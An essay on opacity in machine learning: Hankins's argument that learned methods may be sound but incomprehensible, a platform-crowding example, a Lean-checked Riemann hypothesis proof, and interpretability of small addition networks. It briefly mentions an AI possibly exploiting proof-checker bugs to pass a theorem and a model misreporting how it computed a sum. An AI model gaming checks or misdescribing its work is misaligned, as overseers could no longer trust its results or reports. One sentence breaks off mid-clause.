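# Whether machine-learned methods can be correct yet incomprehensible to their overseers

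## The claim, step by step, and the terms it needs

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote for the task. Such programs recognise images, steer cars and prove theorems. Their builders can usually say how well a program does on a test, but often cannot say how it does it. Engineers and philosophers call this the problem of opacity, and they call the programs black boxes because people can see the inputs and outputs but not how the program gets from one to the other. The *overseer* is the person or body that decides whether to let a program do a job, such as watching a railway platform or sorting patients in a hospital, and that has to stop or correct it if it goes wrong. An overseer would normally like to know how the program works.

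Peter Hankins, a philosophy graduate, started the weblog Conscious Entities to straighten out the subject of consciousness with "a couple of short essays", according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Peter Hankins*. He was still writing it years later. In January 2019 he put an unusually strong version of the worry about opacity into a few lines of the Conscious Entities post *Explaining to humans*. Broken into steps, it runs like this:

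1. Deep learning systems probably use methods that are sound but that human beings could not understand even in principle.
2. Unless people understand a method, they cannot be sure that it will not fail.
3. When these systems fail, they fail suddenly and catastrophically.
4. People, by contrast, often make mistakes that are small or that someone can put right.

Hankins thought the unknowable methods might be a valuable addition to the tools people have, and he did not conclude that nobody should use such systems. In an earlier post on Conscious Entities, in September 2016, he had considered a ban on any system without an algorithm that people can examine, and had noted that it would reduce efficiency and perhaps rule out some kinds of automation altogether.

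People are opaque as well as machines. Nobody can explain in detail how a brain recognises a face, and the 2016 post remarks on how alike networks and brains are in this respect. Railways and hospitals employ people anyway. The comparison therefore rests on how people and machines fail, which is more an empirical question than a philosophical one. One reader replied under the 2019 post that organic intelligences are often unreliable too, and that the aim should be an error rate better than that of "your average bored distracted human". That is a fair aim, but Hankins was worried about the size and suddenness of mistakes, which an error rate does not measure. A clerk who makes a hundred one-pound errors a year has a worse error rate than a machine that makes a single million-pound error, but the clerk's errors lose far less money.

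### How a network learns

Deep learning uses neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, and combines the results into a number that it passes on. The weights start out arbitrary, so the network's first answers are arbitrary too. Training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, means running examples through the network and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. If the network labels a picture of a packed platform "not crowded", the training program nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. It repeats this process, sometimes for billions of examples. Some units come to respond to patterns that no programmer specified, such as edges in the early layers and faces or whole objects in the later ones. The result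 of training is a list of weights. AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, has more than 60 million of them, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, the article by the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein that prompted Hankins's 2016 post. Programmers do write one algorithm to adjust the weights and another to run the finished network, as a reader pointed out to Hankins and he conceded, but neither contains instructions for recognizing a crowd. The procedure for telling a crowded platform from an empty one exists only as the combined effect of the weights, and that procedure is the *learned method*.

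*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates prediction opacity, which concerns how a trained network gets from an input to an answer, from learning opacity, which concerns how training produced that network. Learning opacity persists even for someone with full access to the learning mechanism, including the training algorithm.

Alan Turing (1950) anticipated this. He proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. He observed that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able, to some extent, to predict what it will do. But he wrote that learnt processes never give complete certainty of result, since if they did, nobody could unlearn them.

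*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) says that the strategies the company's models learn "arrive inscrutable" to the developers. It also describes how researchers traced the way the language model Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. One path through the network approximates the sum, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one, so asking the model is not a reliable way to learn its method. But the method was easy to follow once researchers had found it.

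### What it is not to understand

For an overseer, to *comprehend* a method is to be able to say why it works and predict where it will stop working. A method is *incomprehensible in practice* if nobody understands it now, because it is too long or too tangled or because nobody has tried. It is *incomprehensible in principle* if no human being could understand it, however much time and help they had. Hankins asserts incomprehensibility in principle in 2019. The reason he gave in 2016 was "brute complexity", meaning that a method may be too complex for a person to take in even when they have all the details. It isn't obvious that brute complexity is enough to support his claim. A person could read AlexNet's weights aloud in about six years, at one a second for eight hours a day, but would learn nothing from doing so. They would still need a shorter account of what the weights do together,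 and the number of weights doesn't determine whether such an account exists.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) precisely defines a related idea, epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge. For a proof, these are roughly the steps that help to justify the theorem. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all these elements. Opacity depends on the person and the time as well as the process, so a proof can be opaque to a student in March and clear to the same student in June. Because one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque, avoiding opacity may require more knowledge than an overseer needs.

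Humphreys counted most computer simulations as essentially opaque because they run too fast and are too complex for any person or group to follow in practice. He dismissed the reply that people could in principle work everything out without computers as "a philosophical fantasy". A calculation that would take a person a million years is therefore essentially opaque for Humphreys, but anyone who allows unlimited time would call it incomprehensible only in practice. Writers who agree about the facts can easily disagree about how to classify such a calculation.

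Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. Their case for opacity in practice is strong, because nobody can inspect that many connections and developers may replace a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing it. For opacity in principle they argue, among other things, that the relevant mathematics may not be known yet and that a system sets part of its own program, possibly with no human watching. These obstacles are real, but they do not show that no human could ever understand the result. A better candidate for opacity in principle is a network whose internal features match nothing people have words for. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that Humphreys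 later extended his idea to neural networks under the name "representational opacity", and that he and a co-author, Alvarado, asked whether some of these representations are permanently unknowable but left the question open.

Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to answer this question with an impossibility result. His example is a mortgage lender's network that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation listing every fact and weight would be accurate but useless, because it would just copy the network. An explanation naming the top two facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other ninety-eight contributed and might have changed the answer. He calls a decision unexplainable when no explanation of it is both fully accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible when no human could completely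 understand any fully accurate explanation. Read strictly, the two definitions are nearly the same, but they usefully separate the difficulty of producing an explanation from the difficulty of understanding one. A chess program could justify a queen sacrifice by laying out the forced checkmate twelve moves later, and a player could follow it. But such justifications can be any length, and past some length nobody could survey the whole explanation even though it exists.

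Yampolskiy argues from a fact about data compression that some decisions must be unexplainable. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits and only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no procedure can shorten all of them without losing information. The counting is right, but it shows only that some strings cannot be shortened, not that any particular network's decisions are among them. A network that does well on new cases has presumably learned some regularity, which makes a shorter description possible. An overseer also doesn't need a lossless account. A description that leaves out ninety-eight facts is good enough if the lender can use it to work out which applicants the network will misjudge.

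An incomprehensible *output* is different from an incomprehensible *inner procedure*. Some programs produce an object that people can examine afterwards, such as a proof or a design. Nautilus describes a case from 1996 in which Adrian Thompson of Sussex University had software rearrange circuit components over thousands of rounds until it found a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The circuit worked almost perfectly and used fewer parts than an engineer would have, but several of the parts it needed had no connection to the rest. Thompson dissected it and found, after several experiments, that it depended on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring components. It failed completely when he copied the layout to another batch of components or changed the temperature of the room. In Thompson's case the output, the circuit itself, was hard to understand, whereas the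 mortgage network's output is a "yes" or "no" that everybody understands, reached by a procedure that is hard to understand.

The difference matters because people can sometimes check an output regardless of how it was produced. To do this they need a *specification*, an exact statement of what a correct result or correct behaviour is. A machine may then be able to check a *certificate*, which establishes correctness against the specification whether or not anybody comprehends it. The standard example is a formal proof in computer-readable form. An inner procedure that receives new inputs every day is harder to certify, because the proof would have to cover all those inputs. Overseers mostly rely instead on a *track record*, the successes and failures observed in tests and in use.

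### A platform in summer

Hankins's 2016 post illustrates most of the argument with one example. A program has to judge from pictures whether a station platform is dangerously full. In the training pictures, it only needs to measure how dark the white platform area is, because more people make it darker. This method also works in service until summer, when people wear light-coloured clothes that don't darken the area as much.

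Some invented numbers illustrate the failure. Suppose darkness runs from 0 to 100, an empty platform reads 10, and each person in a winter coat adds 0.3. Danger begins at 200 people, so training sets the alarm threshold at 10 + 0.3 × 200 = 70. In winter, a crowd of 250 reads 85 and sets off the alarm, while a crowd of 150 reads 55 and doesn't. In summer clothes each person adds only 0.1, so a crowd of 250 reads 35. The alarm won't sound until there are (70 − 10) / 0.1 = 600 people on the platform, three times the number at which danger begins.

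No amount of winter testing would have revealed the problem. If 1,000 randomly chosen winter pictures produce no error, an overseer can be 95 percent confident that the error rate on winter pictures is below about 0.3 percent, but can conclude nothing about July. An overseer who knew that the network was measuring darkness would have quickly seen the problem without any tests. This is the best case for Hankins's view that people need to understand a method before they can rely on it.

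The example gives less support to the word "sudden". An *abrupt failure* is a large failure that no smaller failure or visible warning preceded, but passengers change into light clothes over weeks, so smaller failures come first. In April, when half the passengers wear light clothes, each person adds 0.2 on average and the alarm goes off at 300 people instead of 200. A guard who occasionally counted heads would notice. If the staff watch only the alarm, the failure will seem abrupt on the first hot day with a big crowd.

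How much harm a mistake does depends on who acts on the output. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a human decides what happens next, that person can catch the mistake by checking the video footage. Although nobody could have foreseen it, the mistake is then a *recoverable error*, one that somebody notices and corrects before it does lasting harm. If the same learned method runs in a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, possibly out of radio range, there may be no one who can stop it.

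Copies of the same machine can all fail at once, which is called *correlated failure*. Fifty guards at fifty stations misjudge crowds for different reasons, mostly on different days, but fifty copies of one darkness detector all miss crowds on the same warm Saturday. Correlated failure can make a machine's mistakes worse than a person's even when they are rarer.

### Sound methods and lucky ones

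A *sound method* gives right answers throughout its stated range, not just on the tested examples, and does so for reasons that hold throughout that range. Whether the darkness method was sound therefore depends on the range. It was sound for white platforms and dark coats, at least with the invented numbers. But if the range is this platform all year, the method was only *lucky*, meaning that it passed its tests for a reason that did not hold everywhere the railway meant to use it.

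This exposes a tension in Hankins's argument. A truly sound method cannot fail within its range. If one of these systems fails catastrophically, and the hardware has not broken, then either its method was not sound or somebody used it outside the range. The methods whose soundness he grants and the methods he fears cannot be quite the same ones. The argument survives, I'd say in an altered form if pressed to<br>

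## A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that computers checked and people could not read

Pure mathematics provides the clearest case of people relying on a result that nobody understood. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, for many mathematicians the most important open problem in their subject. The four-page announcement did not contain the proof, which consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of code in a language called Lean. There was no paper setting out the proof for mathematicians to read. Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the files had any comments.

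In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes, is zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that, if the hypothesis is true, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge and Claude also proved the matching statement for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

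Many reports said the proof was 250,000 pages long. The number came from a footnote in which Alpöge said he had amused himself by producing a written version that passed 250,000 pages. A few days later he called this a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) put the true length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge apologised but said he had not made the pages up, and he withdrew nothing about the proof itself, according to the Taiwanese newspaper report *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (自由時報, 2026). He admitted that he had set out to make the document long, so neither number shows how long the argument has to be. The figure of 17 million lines is firmer, because anyone can download the lines and count them.

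### How Lean certifies a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for stating theorems and writing proofs in a language exact enough for a machine to check. The author, human or AI, writes the statement and then a proof, usually with software that fills in routine steps. Lean expands this into a complete chain of elementary inferences. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference against a fixed list of rules. For example, one rule allows inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". The kernel contains no number theory, and it rejects the proof if even one inference out of millions breaks the rules.

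The kernel checks only the finished chain, so nobody needs to know how Claude found the proof. Claude may have used a poor method or gone wrong thousands of times along the way. If the finished chain contains a false step, the proof doesn't pass, and the author finds out and tries again. In the terms of this subject, the chain is a certificate, and most of Claude's mistakes are recoverable errors that waste only computer time.

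People still need to take some care before accepting a certificate. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask of any Lean code, especially code written by an AI, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). The day after the announcement, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, answered all four in the proof's favour in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). By then Sutherland, who had begun checking the proof at MIT within hours of its release, had already published a table of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

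1. Does the formal statement match the one mathematicians have in mind? Alpöge did not have to write his own. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had gone over it carefully.

2. Does the code compile? All 175,187 files compiled for Sutherland without an error, and dozens of other people reported the same. This takes serious equipment. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier proof, 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

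3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a lookalike? Somewhere in 17 million lines an author could redefine a term so that a famous name belongs to an easy theorem. Volunteers therefore put the statement into a separate file that draws only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Sutherland also found the 8,322 Mathlib files underneath identical, byte for byte, to the official ones.

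4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in the checker? The volunteers exported the proof as an inert file of about 62 gigabytes, so that no hidden code could interfere with the test. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which means that nobody had slipped in an extra assumption.

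Sutherland's table showed some failures on the first evening. Older versions of two checkers could not process the file because they did not support one kind of definition in it, though a newer version of one of them accepted the whole proof in a little over three minutes. Another checker reached its step limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. Each problem had a definite place and cause, so he could deal with it without knowing any of the mathematics. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate run at the University of Waterloo in which the independent checker nanoda checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors.

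### The lines a person still has to read

No program can check whether a formal statement means what people intend, and Buzzard gives an example of how easy it is to get one wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone might type this into Lean as a claim about all natural numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the typed version is false. Lean still compiles it, although nobody could prove it.

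A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because an AI can prove it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for about 290 of their theorems. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code would have wrongly concluded that the code verified the main theorem.

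For the Riemann proof there is very little to read. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, which goes through the text clause by clause, the count comes to nineteen lines for all five theorems that Alpöge and Claude proved, or twenty-four with the list of axioms. Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis itself takes up two of them. In ordinary notation it is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2.

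The statement excludes negative even numbers because it would otherwise be false, since ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. It also includes the condition s ≠ 1. The zeta function goes to infinity at 1 and has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one, about −0.977. The first formal statement of the hypothesis left this condition out. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. Because the value is not 0, the condition makes no difference. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, were able to notice the problem because the text was two lines long.

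The formal statements of some other results are much harder to check. Stating the Hodge conjecture formally takes over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. When the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's meaning depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He remarked that the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. This is an uncomfortable position for an overseer, and the Riemann proof avoided it because the zeta function is a standard object that people had already defined, studied and argued about in Lean.

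### Trust in the checker

A checker is software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that for years people found very few bugs in Lean's kernel that might let a false theorem through. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs, and a few turned up in quick succession in Lean's kernel, the independent checkers and other proof assistants. Some people began to wonder whether an AI given a difficult theorem to prove might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen any AI try this without being asked, but an exploit would be easy to hide in 17 million lines that nobody has read.

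The usual defence is to run several checkers, in the hope that a bug in one is absent from the others. Breitner wanted something stronger, a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability, and the result was con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote both the program and the reliability proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that it can all be interpreted as true statements about sets. No false statement can have such an interpretation, so con-leche's method cannot accept a proof of one, provided set theory is consistent.

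De Moura, who created Lean, does not regard con-leche as infallible. A program can follow a correct method and still go wrong if the compiler that turns it into machine instructions has a fault. So Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A false proof would now get through only if a compiler fault occurred in both languages, in the same place.

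These checks are partly circular. Claude found much of the Riemann proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude's help. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable, so a bad enough bug in that kernel could in theory undermine both checkers. But other people wrote nanoda and another checker, lean4lean, and anyone whose computer has enough memory can download the exported proof and run the check again. Readers still have to trust that ordinary set theory is consistent and that half a dozen programs do not share a fault that this proof happens to trigger. Few human referees can offer that much assurance. Three of OpenAI's October papers, none of them with Lean code, have already had to be recalled because of a sign error.

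Hankins's second step was that people can be sure a method will not fail only if they understand it. In this case, people understood the method used to check the proof, though not the proof itself. The kernel has few rules, and specialists know why each is safe. People who could not follow a page of the proof could therefore be surer of it than of most proofs they had read.

### What mathematicians were missing

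A version of this dispute goes back fifty years. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through well over a thousand cases that nobody could check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and confirm it. He thought a theorem that depends on a computer run was closer to an experimental finding. Mathematicians could at least read Appel and Haken's strategy, even though they couldn't check the cases by hand. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, nobody outside Anthropic had even the strategy in readable form, and he admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved.

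Terence Tao had anticipated this. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), published in August, warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. Tao did not doubt that such a proof would be correct, but he argued that mathematicians had always wanted several things from a solved problem and had never needed to list them, because they came together. Someone who proved a theorem had to understand it, and would then write it up, teach it, and supply colleagues with new techniques. An AI can deliver the proof without the rest. Tao therefore splits the work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and building it into the standard theory. He suggests that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and writes that a proof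 no human can explain "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and question the word "proof". They think a proof is something mathematicians can understand and pass on to one another. It gives each of them a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle anyone can check the argument for themselves. A mathematician who believes the Riemann hypothesis because the checkers accepted 17 million lines has no such reason.

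This argument is stronger about insight than about belief. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, so they need not take Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for it. They have to trust the machine, but readers of ordinary proofs trust a good deal as well. De Toffoli and Duede themselves describe ordinary proofs as often incomplete, full of unstated assumptions and "peppered with small mistakes". The triumph was therefore not empty as evidence that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians knew hardly more about why it is true on 21 November than on the 19th. Buzzard's advice had been more modest than either position. He said that Lean code carries an important signal about correctness once somebody has run the tests.

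The proof Alpöge announced was correct although people could not read it, while a proof they could read, posted the same day, contained mistakes. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted this second proof, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI and was also aiming at the generalized hypothesis. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months, and Vakil had not planned to release it for another year. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that about eight hours later Vakil added a note because several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by Masullo's own account, the manuscript is far from ready.

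The Clay Mathematics Institute also requires more than correctness for its million-dollar prize. At least two years must have passed since the solution appeared in a qualifying publication, and mathematicians must generally accept it. A Lean proof would not meet these rules just by being accepted by proof-checking kernels, however many there were.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The usual reply to Tao's worry is that first proofs are often ugly and later mathematicians tidy them up. Alpöge predicted that others would simplify his argument massively, perhaps at once. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in Torres's summary, thought that distilling the ideas would take years.

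Volunteers first tried to trim the code. The final argument took up only 6.6 percent of it. The rest built the tools that the argument needs, many of them established theories that Mathlib had never included. Deleting everything that the final theorems did not use would have saved 8 percent at most, and the trimmed version never compiled. Then on 25 November Luke Sernau, also of Anthropic, released a version that he had rewritten with colleagues and Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a second edition of about 300,000 lines has notes to guide a human reader. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six checkers, which all accepted it. Jay estimated that 76,000 lines might correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The estimate assumes that the original was equivalent to 250,000 pages, so it deserves little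 weight, but there is precedent for a proof of about a thousand pages.

People can now also see the proof's outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, breaks the argument into one hard estimate and two steps of a familiar kind. Roughly, each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the error in predictions about primes, and the wave's height grows like x^β, where β is the zero's real part. Ignoring constant factors, a zero on the critical line, where β = 1/2, makes a wave about 10^50 high at x = 10^100, while a zero with β = 0.6 would make one about 10^60 high. The hard estimate shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below roughly √x throughout stretches that begin as far out as one likes. A zero to the right of the line would make the sums exceed that bound, so there can be none. Any zero to the left would have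 a mirror image on the right, so there can be none there either.

Nearly all the difficulty lies in the estimate. It needs chains of about √x theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, and Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that length. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with help from three AI systems, covers only the zeta function. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate, but reduces the estimate to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. A mathematician who wants to know why those claims are true still has to consult the Lean code.

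On 20 November, people had only code and a four-page note to lecture from. By the beginning of December, they could follow the proof's strategy but were still working on its hardest part. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof.

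AI-written proofs may be hard to read partly because they rely more on definitions and axioms than human proofs do. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models write new proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, then compared the earlier results each proof cites with those cited in a standard English edition. The overlap, measured as the number of citations two proofs share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged about 0.37 between AI and human proofs and about 0.68 between separate runs of the same model. Definitions and axioms made up roughly 40 percent of the models' citations, compared with 13 percent in the human text. For one proposition about proportions, Euclid cites three earlier theorems, while the AI proof starts from the definition of proportion. Instructing the models to prefer established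 theorems made almost no difference.

A proof in this style spells out every step without pointing out the important ones. It is tiring to follow, but it uses much of the same mathematics. In the proofs that took a truly different route from Euclid's, about half of the extra citations were to results that Euclid's own proof depends on indirectly. The study covers elementary mathematics in ordinary prose and compares it with a single human text, so it cannot show what happened in 17 million lines of Lean. It does suggest that an AI proof may be unreadable even when people could grasp every idea in it.

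None of this supports Hankins's claim that such methods are beyond human understanding in principle. The Riemann proof was incomprehensible in practice in November, but within a week a rewriting had removed more than 99 percent of its length. The case does count against his second step, at least as a general rule, because people were rightly sure of a result whose proof they could not follow. They could be sure because about twenty lines defined a correct result and a machine could check everything else. That check covered only the finished proof. Claude's way of finding proofs remains as opaque as before, and the certificate gives no assurance about Claude's next output. The platform alarm could not be checked in the same way, because it met new conditions in summer and nobody has a twenty-line definition of a dangerous crowd.

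## A small network whose method of addition was worked out

Nobody can yet say how Claude finds a proof, but researchers have sometimes used a much smaller network's weights to work out the method it learned. The best-known example is a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12, and addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 113 hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do these sums and then tried to determine how it did them.

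The network was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but it had only one layer and roughly 226,000 weights, while the largest models in 2026 have trillions. It took in two numbers from 0 to 112 and scored each of the 113 possible answers, and its output was the answer with the highest score. The input represented each number as a bare label, so nothing in it indicated that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it ended up adding nearly all the other pairs correctly too. It had evidently learned some general method, but the list of weights didn't show what the method was.

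### Addition on a circle

The network represents each number as an angle. If seven numbers share a circle, each step from one to the next is a seventh of a turn, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. A total of more than one turn wraps round, which takes care of the remainder. The network holds the sines and cosines of the angles and combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

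cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A similar identity gives sin(x + y). The last step compares the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer c, and gives c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the size of the clock, and k, the frequency, is the number of turns the numbers make before they come back to the start. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns. When p is prime, that happens only if c is the right answer, so the right answer always gets the top score.

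Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The ordinary sum is 9, which leaves 2 after taking away 7. With k = 1, the number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90 and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43, so the identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 for the cosine of the sum. The other identity gives a sine of 0.97. Together they pick out 102.9 degrees, which is where 2 sits. The scores are:

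| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the correct answer, 2, scores 0.38 higher than the next-highest candidates, 1 and 3. With two frequencies, the margin is 1.60, because candidates next to the right answer on one circle are further from it on the other. The extra frequencies matter far more on a large clock. With 113 hours, a single frequency gives a margin of only 0.0015, which a little imprecision in the weights would eliminate. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which give a margin of about 2.4 if all five count equally.

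The margin is also the same for every pair, because the formula depends on a and b only through their sum. The method is therefore correct for all 12,769 pairs, and anyone who knows some trigonometry can understand why.

### Removing parts of the network

A formula can match a network's outputs even if the network computes them another way. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested their explanation by removing or replacing parts of the network and measuring the loss, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the right answers. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest had been making the network's predictions worse.

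The researchers also tested their explanation by altering the network's internals, which is a much stronger test than asking whether the explanation sounds right. They replaced 433 of the network's 512 hidden units, each with a simple expression in sines and cosines of one frequency. The loss rose by 3 percent and the accuracy didn't change. Finally, they removed from the hidden units' output only the part that carried the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

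The decoding also explained an oddity in the training, a pattern called grokking. The network got the training pairs right early on but failed on new pairs for thousands more passes through the data, then suddenly improved on them. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done throughout training with only the five frequencies. For about the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training pairs. The circle method formed gradually over the next 8,000, while the score on new pairs stayed poor. That score jumped only once the memorised answers had begun to fade.

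The change had been building up inside the network for most of the training, although it looked abrupt in the test score. This gives some hope of finding warnings of sudden failures too. But the researchers could measure the buildup only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network would use, and they could not predict when a jump would come.

### A clock or a pizza

Networks trained on the same task do not always learn the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a clock with 59 hours and called the method above the Clock. In some of the networks, they held constant the attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input counts. This removed an easy way to do the multiplication in the trigonometric identity. These networks still learned to add, but by a different method, which the researchers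 called the Pizza.

A Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, in a direction that still depends on a + b, and the network identifies which slice it falls in. The average gets closer to the centre as the two points get further apart, which weakens every score by a factor of |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. On the seven-hour clock with k = 1, the factor for 5 and 4 is 0.90, and the right answer scores 0.34 higher than the next best. For 5 and 2, which lie almost opposite each other, the factor is 0.22 and the margin is only 0.08. Adding the frequency k = 2 raises that margin to 0.76, because 5 and 2 are close together on the second circle.

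Zhong and colleagues could therefore predict which sums a weakened Pizza network would get wrong. When they left one network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 percent. An overseer needs this kind of understanding, which includes knowing where the method will fail.

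Specialists still disagree about the details. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had published, and found nearly the same flat disc of points in the hidden units of both. They concluded that the two kinds of network use one algorithm and that the Clock, as Zhong's group described it, does not arise in practice. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) reports new networks whose outputs are firmly on the Clock side. They score between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong's test of whether outputs ignore a − b, where anything below 0.6 counts as a Pizza.

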